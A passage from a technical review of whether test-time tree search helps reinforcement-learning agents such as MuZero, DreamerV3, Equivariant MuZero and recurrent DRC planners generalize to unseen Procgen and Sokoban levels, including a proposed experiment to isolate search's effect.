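| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Plain MuZero did equally well on its training levels in every row, but its score on unseen levels rose nearly tenfold with more training levels. Going from 100 to 500 training levels added 0.21 to that score, about four times what planning appeared to add at 500 levels. The Minipacman results were similar, as the number of training mazes explained about three times as much variation as the search budget.

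The agents trained on ten levels also searched with 50 simulations before every move at test time, but still played hardly better than the masked agent. So test-time search did not make up for a lack of training levels. It may have helped a little, since the policy prior alone could have scored even lower.

Self-supervised losses hardly helped with ten training levels and helped most with more varied data. Anand and colleagues take this as a warning that tests on a single environment can miss improvements that matter for generalization. An agent can learn to predict the next frame of ten levels by memorising them, which would explain why the losses helped so little, but the study did not test this. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from one seed each, and those for unlimited levels from one or two. Reconstruction's 0.93 in the last row is well ahead of the other losses, but it needs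 to be replicated before anyone builds on it, especially since reconstruction scored lowest of the three at 500 levels.

### World-model agents that act without search

Some agents learn a world model, use it only to train a policy, and then act directly from the policy. A high score for such an agent on unseen Procgen levels would show that test-time search isn't necessary, but not whether it could help.

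DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known example. Its world model learns largely by reconstructing what it observes, and its policy and value networks train on imagined sequences of 15 steps. When playing, the agent samples from the policy network without lookahead. After 50 million frames of hard-mode Procgen, it reached a mean normalised score of about 66 out of 100, matching the best specialised agent in the paper's comparison.

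This score is higher than MuZero's 0.50 on unseen levels, but it doesn't show that an agent without search generalizes better, because Hafner and colleagues trained on the unlimited supply of levels and had no separate test set. Most levels the agent met were new, but it had trained on so many that few contained anything unfamiliar. The fair comparison is with the last row of the table above, where plain MuZero scored 0.68 and MuZero with reconstruction scored 0.93, both after 30 million frames.

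In that comparison, DreamerV3, which doesn't use search, matched plain MuZero (assuming that both studies normalised their scores in the same way) and fell well short of MuZero with reconstruction. Neither result isolates the effect of search, because DreamerV3 also has a much larger network than most agents of its time, a model that can represent random events, and a different learning algorithm. Its Procgen score also comes from only one seed. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping DreamerV3's representations on 14 tasks, performance dropped far more than when they stopped the reward and value losses from doing so. Plain MuZero has no reconstruction loss, so it also lacks the loss that contributed more to DreamerV3's performance in that experiment.

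*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) tests agents on unseen levels. Its world model trained on a million recorded moves from 200 levels of each game, a mixture of random, middling and expert play. An agent then trained inside the frozen model and was tested on levels from 201 onwards, in games that included Maze. The study varied how far ahead the agent imagined during training, from a fixed 15 steps to anything between 5 and 22. Because this is a training choice, the study can show how well training in an imagined world transfers, but it does not test search at the moment of action.

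No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to switch search on and off in one trained agent on unseen Procgen levels. Recent Procgen work on unseen levels often concerns model-free agents, such as the Q-learning agents of *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). These agents train on levels 0 to 199 in easy mode and are tested on the endless sequence that starts at level 200. Their easy-mode scores are not comparable with those above, because Cobbe and colleagues normalize scores with different constants in the two modes. A raw score of 5 in Maze becomes 0 in easy mode and 0.17 in hard mode.

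### The missing experiment

The simplest test would start with MuZero agents that have finished training on levels 0 to 499 in hard mode. Without changing their networks, an experimenter would let each agent play the same levels with several ways of choosing moves:

| Choice of move | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Sample from the policy prior | the agent without search |
| The prior's most likely move | separates greedier play from lookahead |
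| One-step lookahead | the rule that the Q-learning rivals use |
| Tree search with 50 simulations | the agent as it trained |
| Tree search with 10, 200 and 800 simulations | whether more search helps or harms |
| Tree search in the real game | how much the learned model's errors cost |

Each method would play both training levels and levels from 500 onwards, without any exploratory moves. If $S$ is the average score, the number of interest is

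$$D = \big(S^{\text{search}}_{\text{new}} - S^{\text{prior}}_{\text{new}}\big) - \big(S^{\text{search}}_{\text{train}} - S^{\text{prior}}_{\text{train}}\big).$$

A positive $D$ means that search helps more on new levels than on familiar ones, as one would expect if it corrected the networks' errors on new levels. For a fair comparison, search should play its most-visited move when the prior plays its most likely one. Otherwise, part of $D$ could come from one method playing less randomly than the other.

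Because both methods use the same networks, differences in overall strength between seeds cancel out, and the 0.07 spread that made the earlier comparison uncertain matters much less. Testing both methods on the same levels also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that search solves 30% of new mazes and the prior 25%, and that their results differ in 15% of mazes. With 1,000 shared mazes, the standard error of the 5-point gain is 1.2 points. With 1,000 separate mazes for each method, it would be 2.0. Five or more training seeds would still be necessary, because the benefit of search may differ from one trained network to another.

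Searching in the real game is feasible because Procgen is deterministic, so replaying the same moves from the same seed leads back to the same position. But in Chaser the seed also fixes the enemies' apparently random decisions, and playing the game forward during search would reveal them in advance. Ms. Pacman's simulator leaked hidden information in a similar way. Maze and Heist suit this arm better because they have no enemies. Maze also has the largest gap between familiar and new levels, and so the most errors for search to correct.

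A second stage would separate the two uses of search in training, which are choosing actions and making policy targets. Reanalyse makes this fairly easy because it runs the search for policy targets on stored states. One set of agents could play from the prior during training and use search only for the targets, while another used search for both. Each set would then play new levels with and without search. This stage requires new training runs, each of which took two eight-chip TPU machines for learning and a third for playing in the 2021 study. The first stage needs only saved networks and enough computation to play the levels.

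## Changing the network architecture instead of the search

MuZero agents trained on a few mazes performed far worse than agents trained on many, even with a perfect simulator. Some researchers have therefore kept the planning and redesigned the networks to build in general knowledge about mazes, so that the agent doesn't have to learn it from a few levels. Their results help show which component has to generalize, although most of these studies don't measure what search adds at test time.

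### Mazes that differ only by a rotation

If someone turns a maze a quarter-turn clockwise, a corridor that led down now leads left. A person who knows the original route can still follow it in the turned maze. A MuZero agent may fail, because its networks process the turned maze as an unfamiliar image. In *Equivariant MuZero*, Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) built networks that treat the two mazes as the same problem.

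A network $f$ is equivariant to rotation if turning its input turns its output in the same way:

$$f(Rx) = R\,f(x)$$

Here $R$ is a quarter-turn. For the policy prior, this means that "left" gets the same probability in the turned maze as "down" in the original. Rewards and values are single numbers without a direction, so turning the maze should not change them, and $V(Rx) = V(x)$. This special case is called invariance.

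The encoder achieves this by running one convolutional network $h$ on the maze $X$ in all four orientations and storing the results in order:

$$z = \big(h(X),\; h(RX),\; h(R^2X),\; h(R^3X)\big)$$

Turning the maze only shifts each of the four parts by one place. In Minipacman, the dynamics network applies the same function to each part, so it preserves their order. The policy network makes a prediction from each part, converts the four predictions to a common orientation and averages them. The value and reward networks use the sum of the parts, which doesn't depend on their order.

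MuZero chooses its moves by search, so equivariant networks alone don't guarantee equivariant moves. Deac and colleagues prove by induction on the number of simulations that the search keeps the symmetry. Before the first simulation, the search trees for the original maze and the turned one match because every visit count and mean return is zero. If the trees match after $t$ simulations, once each action is replaced by its turned counterpart, then every term of the pUCT score matches too, so the second search picks the turned version of each action that the first one picks. It reaches the corresponding leaf, finds the same rewards and value, and backs up the same return, so the trees also match after $t+1$ simulations. For example, if the first search visits "down" seven times, "right" twice and "up" once, the second visits "left" seven times, "down" twice and "right" once. Ties between actions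 could break the match, so the search has to settle them at random.

The same proof shows that search cannot correct an error that the networks make in every orientation. If the value function overestimates the value of a dead end in the original maze, it does the same in the other three versions, and the error affects the search in the same way each time.

### Which networks need the symmetry

Deac and colleagues trained their agents on five Minipacman mazes of 14 by 14 cells, then tested them on the same mazes with new starting positions, on rotated copies of those mazes, and on different mazes. Standard MuZero scored much lower on the rotated and different mazes than on the training mazes. Equivariant MuZero scored as well on the rotated mazes as on the originals, which mostly confirms that the implementation matches the proof. Its scores also held up fairly well on the different mazes,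 which the proof does not cover.

One likely reason is that an equivariant agent trained on five mazes learns as much about corridors as if it had seen all four rotations of each, or 20 mazes. The natural control is therefore an ordinary MuZero agent trained on all 20 rotated versions. Deac and colleagues mention this kind of data augmentation as a simpler method that makes networks only approximately equivariant, but they did not include it in the comparison. They found that the differences between agents shrank when all of them trained on 100 or more maps, at least 20 times as many. The built-in symmetry thus seems to replace some of the training levels that an ordinary agent needs.

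They also swapped single components to see which ones had to be equivariant:

| Agent in Minipacman | Result |
|---|---|
| All networks equivariant | same score on rotated mazes as on training mazes |
| Standard policy network, the rest equivariant | no significant loss |
| Standard encoder, the rest equivariant | falls to the level of standard MuZero |

The encoder result fits the earlier argument that the encoder's errors affect everything in the tree. With a standard encoder, the hidden state of a rotated maze is not a reordering of the original maze's, so the symmetry in the later networks doesn't help.

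The policy result is more relevant to search. In a rotated maze, a standard policy network can give the wrong moves a high probability while the value function and the learned model still handle the maze correctly. The agent lost little performance, as would be expected if search overruled the prior. But corridors run in all four directions within any one maze, so the policy network may have learned most of the symmetry already, leaving search nothing to correct. Playing the prior's most likely move without search on the rotated mazes would distinguish these explanations, but all the agents in the comparison used search.

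In Chaser, the agents trained on 500 levels, many more than in Minipacman. Because the game's actions are more complex, Deac and colleagues used a standard policy network and made the other networks equivariant. This agent consistently beat the others, so the advantage of equivariance can persist with more training levels. Anand and colleagues also raised MuZero's Chaser scores considerably with self-supervised losses, so built-in symmetry is not the only way to improve the networks for this game.

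In both games, the new architecture changed training as well as play, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from search at test time.

### Shortest paths on predicted costs

Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization*, replaced both the tree search and the value function. One network looks at the last two images and predicts a cost for each cell of a grid at each of several future time steps. Another predicts where the agent is and where it should go. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then finds the cheapest route:

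$$Y^* = \arg\min_{Y}\sum_{i,t} Y_i^t\, C_i^t$$

$C_i^t$ is the predicted cost of cell $i$ at time $t$, and $Y_i^t$ is 1 if the route passes through that cell at that time and 0 otherwise. The agent takes the first step of the route and plans again from the next image.

The networks learn by imitating experts. The loss counts the cells where the planned route differs from the expert's. A small change in the costs usually leaves the route unchanged, so this loss has no useful gradient. Vlastelica and colleagues get one by running the algorithm a second time with slightly altered costs, which are higher for the cells the route should have avoided and lower for the ones it missed. They use the difference between the two routes to determine which costs the network should change. During training they also raise the costs along the expert's route, so the network has to learn costs that make this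 route the best by a margin.

#### Results by number of training levels

They tested the method on the hard mode of three Procgen games: Maze, Chaser and Leaper. In Leaper, the agent crosses a road and a river, and they changed the game so that everything moves in whole grid steps. They compared the method with PPO and with DrAC, a version of PPO that trains on altered images to generalize better.

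| Game | Training levels | Result on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 100 | solves nearly 80%, which PPO and DrAC don't reach even with 1,000 levels |
| Maze | 1,000 | equals PPO trained on 200,000 levels |
| Leaper (grid version) | 1 to 1,000 | DrAC solves more levels, but the planner finds shorter routes |
| Chaser | 10 to 200 | works without a fixed goal; scores appear only in a plot against PPO |

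For comparison, Anand and colleagues' MuZero agent solved about a quarter of new hard-mode mazes after training on 500 levels. But the two agents faced very different learning problems. MuZero had to learn to play from reward alone, while Vlastelica and colleagues gave their agent the routes that Dijkstra's algorithm finds with the true costs. They also assumed the world is a grid with five known actions, so their agent didn't have to learn where each action leads.

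A fairer baseline is a network of similar design, trained on the same expert data, that copies the expert's actions directly without a planner. In a game that Vlastelica and colleagues made, in which a fox dodges moving boxes to reach a jewel, the agent with the planner solved a third of 1,000 new levels after seeing 30 expert routes, while the baseline solved fewer than 50. This is good evidence that a planner inside the policy helps it generalize from little data, but again the planner was present in training as well as at test time. Without the planner, a trained agent would have only a map of costs and no way to choose a move.

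#### Planning without a value function

MuZero's search usually stops after a few steps, so it needs a value function that can precisely evaluate the whole layout of a new maze. In Maze and Leaper, the shortest-path planner instead follows the whole route to the goal, so its decisions depend mainly on whether the network can distinguish walls from open cells and find the goal. These tasks are mostly local and carry over to a new maze much more easily.

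The predicted costs can also be less precise. Suppose each open cell costs 1, the real route passes through 14 open cells, and a shortcut passes through six open cells and one wall. The planner takes the real route as long as the network gives the wall a cost above 8, even if the true cost is 1,000. But the algorithm searches all routes and picks the lowest-cost one, so it will find any wall whose predicted cost is too low, much as a tree search finds overestimated positions. If the agent then walks into the wall, the image and the plan stay the same, so the agent could be stuck there until time runs out.

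Chaser has no single goal, because the agent has to collect orbs all over the maze while avoiding enemies. In this game, the second network learns to predict where an expert would be some steps later, and the planner finds a route there. This prediction partly replaces the value function, because it indicates which places are worth reaching in the long run. Planning without a learned value is therefore only fully possible in games where the agent can see the goal.

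The planning horizon in this design sets how far ahead the network predicts changes in the costs. Longer horizons helped in games with moving obstacles but not in Maze, where nothing changes. Even with a horizon of one step, the algorithm plans a complete route through Maze's fixed costs.

### Recurrent agents that benefit from extra computation

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) removed the explicit planner. Its agent, called DRC, has a stack of recurrent layers whose memory is laid out like the game board, with a set of numbers for each cell. The main version has three layers, which update this memory three times before each move, and it learns from reward alone.

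This agent trained on 900,000 Sokoban levels and solved 99% of unseen levels from the same generator. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for a smaller version with one layer applied once. On levels with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller version.

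The same study gave trained agents up to ten extra computation steps at the start of each level, during which the agent stays still and the network keeps updating its memory from the same image. The extra steps raised the success rate by about 5% on harder levels, which a smaller recurrent agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. A simpler recurrent network without the board-like memory gained nothing. The experiment is a cleaner test of computation at test time than any of the Procgen comparisons, because the levels are new and the trained network is the same with and without the extra steps. However, the computation is not a tree search, and the network learned during training how to use repeated updates.

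#### What the extra steps do

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a new DRC agent and found a similar benefit. Six extra steps raised its success rate on the harder levels by 4.7%, though the rate dropped slightly with more than 16. The gains were largest on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them, which could make the rest of the puzzle unsolvable.

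The agent also takes extra time on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each move reduces its reward. Six extra computation steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of motionless steps, the agent then played the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. The 4.7% gain therefore comes on top of the time the agent already takes, so the total benefit of extra computation is probably larger.

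The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then held steady on the hardest levels but slowly declined on the medium ones. This resembles the pattern in MuZero, where search helps less once the policy has learned to solve a problem.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* decoded the agent's planned routes from its memory with linear classifiers. The decoded plans became more accurate over 15 extra updates. In up to 98.8% of test levels, altering the memory made the agent walk a longer route than it would have chosen. Across snapshots from early training, the agent gained more from extra steps when its memory contained clearer plans.

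*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the network builds these plans. Some of the numbers the network stores for each cell stand for a direction, and a high value means that a box on that cell will move that way. The network's weights extend these paths one cell at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. When the researchers stopped the network from carrying these numbers over between updates, its success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other numbers reduced it by 10.5%.

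The weights that extend a path are the same at every cell, so they work in any layout. They encode part of the local rule of movement that MuZero's dynamics network would need to learn for search to help in a new maze. After the researchers strengthened these weights by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level, though this was only one level. The 2024 study instead replaced the network's output layers with ones that work on any board size. That agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the original board in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that fit on it. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed on anything larger, regardless of the number of extra steps.

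Researchers disagree about whether this process counts as search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* compares it to a search that runs from both ends at once and revises bad plans. The 2024 study defines search as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. It found no sign of such estimates, but reports low confidence in that result. The 2025 study describes stronger paths suppressing weaker ones, which would let the network choose between routes without computing their values.

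### Tree search against a larger network

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* also compares a DRC agent with explicit tree search on the hardest Sokoban levels. The agent, which had nine layers, solved 80% in under 48 minutes of evaluation. Levin tree search, which uses a policy to decide which moves to try first, solved 94% in ten hours with the small one-layer network as its policy. A weak policy with a lot of search therefore solved more unseen levels than a much stronger network without search.

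The comparison favours search. The hardest set consists of levels that a recurrent agent had failed to solve in ten attempts, which selects for levels where acting without search does badly. The tree search also took more than twelve times as long and used the real rules of Sokoban, whereas a MuZero agent in a new maze has only its learned model. A direct test would run MuZero's search with the networks of Equivariant MuZero or a DRC agent, then switch the search off without retraining. If search helped more on new levels when the networks encoded the rules of movement better, the limit on ordinary MuZero would be what its networks have learned, not the search.
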